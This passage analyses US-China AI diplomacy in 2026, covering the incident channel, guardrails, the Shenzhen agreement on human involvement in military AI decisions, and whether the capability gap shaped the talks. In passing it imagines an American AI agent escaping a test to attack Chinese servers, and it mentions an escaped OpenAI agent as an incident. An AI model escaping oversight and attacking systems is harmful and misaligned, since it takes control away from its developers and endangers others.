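The two texts match much more closely than the accounts of the Beijing summit did. They differ mainly in the technology's name. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the English version of the Chinese release still refers to artificial intelligence. The difference hardly matters for an incident channel, but it would matter for a treaty to halt superintelligence.

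Neither text limits what a developer may build. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

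These details will decide whether the channel is useful. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and starts attacking servers in China. An early warning could help Chinese officials stop it and reassure them that Washington had not ordered an attack. But the warning would also reveal that an American laboratory had lost control of a powerful system, and perhaps what the system could do. When the two countries are nearly level in AI, a company or government may be especially reluctant to reveal this, and a vague duty to report "serious" incidents would make it easy for them not to report it.

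The American position on guardrails seems to have changed between the first two summits. After the Beijing summit, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". In September he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). During the visit, Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control.

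The change is what the racing argument would predict, since K3 appeared between the two statements, but it is weak evidence. Trump's comment in May was tentative, and his administration had made dominance its goal a year before K3. He has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), so he may reject guardrails regardless of the gap between US and Chinese AI.

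Bessent's language moved the other way. In a speech on 10 November he said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, and he described the wider relationship in terms of "balance and reciprocity". This was closer to Cai's first condition than Bessent's talk in May of spreading American values to the world. He may just have chosen more diplomatic words a week before travelling to China, but an exchange of test methods is concrete and reciprocal, and it was also high on Singer's and Xiao's lists.

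### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways that differ slightly in meaning. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

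The agreement could affect air-defence systems that fire automatically at incoming missiles if it covers every military decision, but it would change very little if it covers only the start of major operations, since governments already leave those decisions to people. Bessent's other remarks suggest the narrower meaning.

The Shenzhen agreement covers many more weapons than the 2024 statement but seems to require less of the people in charge of them. Biden and Xi affirmed human "control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Bessent spoke of a human being "involved". An officer with ten seconds to approve a target list drawn up by an AI system is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

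McGuire had doubted that the two countries would willingly restrict another military use of AI. The Shenzhen agreement is some evidence against him, because it goes beyond nuclear weapons. But he was thinking of capabilities that would be hard to give up, and Bessent's narrower version does not require either country to give up a weapon. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance either, because satellite images cannot show whether a person approved an order.

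Xi's published remarks focused more on carrying out what the leaders had already agreed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they would draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase they had adopted in May. The plan could set a timetable for the AI dialogue.

Russian president Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a separate meeting, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). A three-way meeting like this would be a natural place to take up Sun's proposal and add Russia to the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons.

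It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November, as both governments had planned, or who would have represented them. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced a separate session. In his remarks after the summit, he discussed the military agreement but reported no exchange of testing methods. If the experts did not meet, the most practical part of the September agreement is already behind schedule.

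The Commerce Department announced its chip-control rule for overseas data centres on Monday 16 November, and the rule took effect the same week, on the day Trump and Xi met. Washington therefore gave up the chance to offer a delay or an exemption in return for something from China.

The timing suggests that progress in AI talks does not have to depend on easing export controls. China could have cancelled the AI discussions in protest, but Xi still agreed to the statement that Bessent described. Either Beijing valued the talks for their own sake, or it thought the statement committed it to so little that refusing would achieve nothing. Either way, easing chip controls was not necessary for a modest agreement, though it might still be necessary for a more demanding one.

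Bessent also kept competition and cooperation separate. He said rivalry over AI would not affect the military agreement, and that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips.

### Did the gap affect the talks?

Because the gap narrowed with K3 in July and then widened again, the meetings can be compared with it in both directions.

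| Meeting | The gap around that time | What the governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva and Lima, 2024 | Most observers thought the American lead was longer than it was in 2026 | To keep nuclear decisions under human control |
| Beijing, May 2026 | CAISI estimated about eight months; Bessent called China "substantially behind" | To start a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | K3 had reduced some estimates to weeks, but had since fallen to ninth on one index | To create the dialogue and an incident channel |
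| Shenzhen, November 2026 | New American models were widening the gap | To involve humans in major military decisions |

The two governments took new steps both when the gap had just narrowed and when it had just widened. Near-parity therefore did not stop them from agreeing on modest measures, although a strong form of the racing argument would have predicted that it would. But they moved no closer to limiting AI development when K3 brought the models closest together. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as involving no commitment to slow down.

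Three summits in six months are too few to show much more, especially since their dates were set by the diplomatic calendar. Several other factors could explain the same steps.

**Fear of cyberattacks** is the best-supported explanation for the revival of the talks. They resumed within weeks of Mythos, and American officials gave it as the reason. China specialists describe a similar change of mind in Beijing. Both governments would have had grounds for concern even if Chinese models had been two years behind, because criminals could also misuse an American model. Near-parity added the prospect that China would soon produce comparable models and might publish their parameters.

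AI incidents gave the talks a more practical purpose. By early September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) had cited the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems as a reason to renew official contact. OpenAI's escaped agent was another incident that month. These events may have helped turn the May discussions into a definite channel, but American officials had already been exploring one before the Beijing summit.

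The trade truce gave both governments a reason to avoid a quarrel. Economic officials ran the AI talks alongside negotiations over tariffs and rare earths, and an AI dialogue was an easy way to show progress while the larger disputes remained unsettled. At the September summit, the two countries extended their truce by only two months. If trade is the main reason for the AI talks, they could stop as soon as the truce breaks down, even if the dangers from AI are growing.

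**Public alarm** is harder to connect to the decisions. The Fudan analysts mention growing calls for regulation, and Americans were about to vote in congressional elections. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, thought Trump wanted the September talks mainly for the campaign and would return to containing China afterwards. The tighter chip rules two weeks after the vote fit that prediction, but the new military agreement in the same week does not.

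Chen also predicted that the September summit would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no concessions on export controls. He was largely right. Two months later, the incident channel had no published threshold, and nobody has explained how either government would verify the Shenzhen agreement. The meetings did almost nothing directly to prevent a race to build dangerous AI.

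Supporters of the meetings point to their emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that this emphasis suggested an effort to make stability between the countries more durable. In September the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An AI channel would be more useful alongside one between military commanders, who might have to decide within minutes whether a cyberattack was deliberate.

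An expert whom China Daily identifies as Teng argued that cooperation was in each country's own interest. He said Washington and Moscow had worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and he called cooperation on AI crime, model testing and infrastructure "responsible self-protection", not a concession. The two governments can cooperate in this way without agreeing on who is ahead. They also found these measures easier than a limit because a limit would require each of them to give something up.

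Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, the decisions left for that meeting appear to include the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce. On AI, the two governments could make progress without a new declaration by naming the officials who will answer the incident channel and agreeing on a few examples of events they would report.
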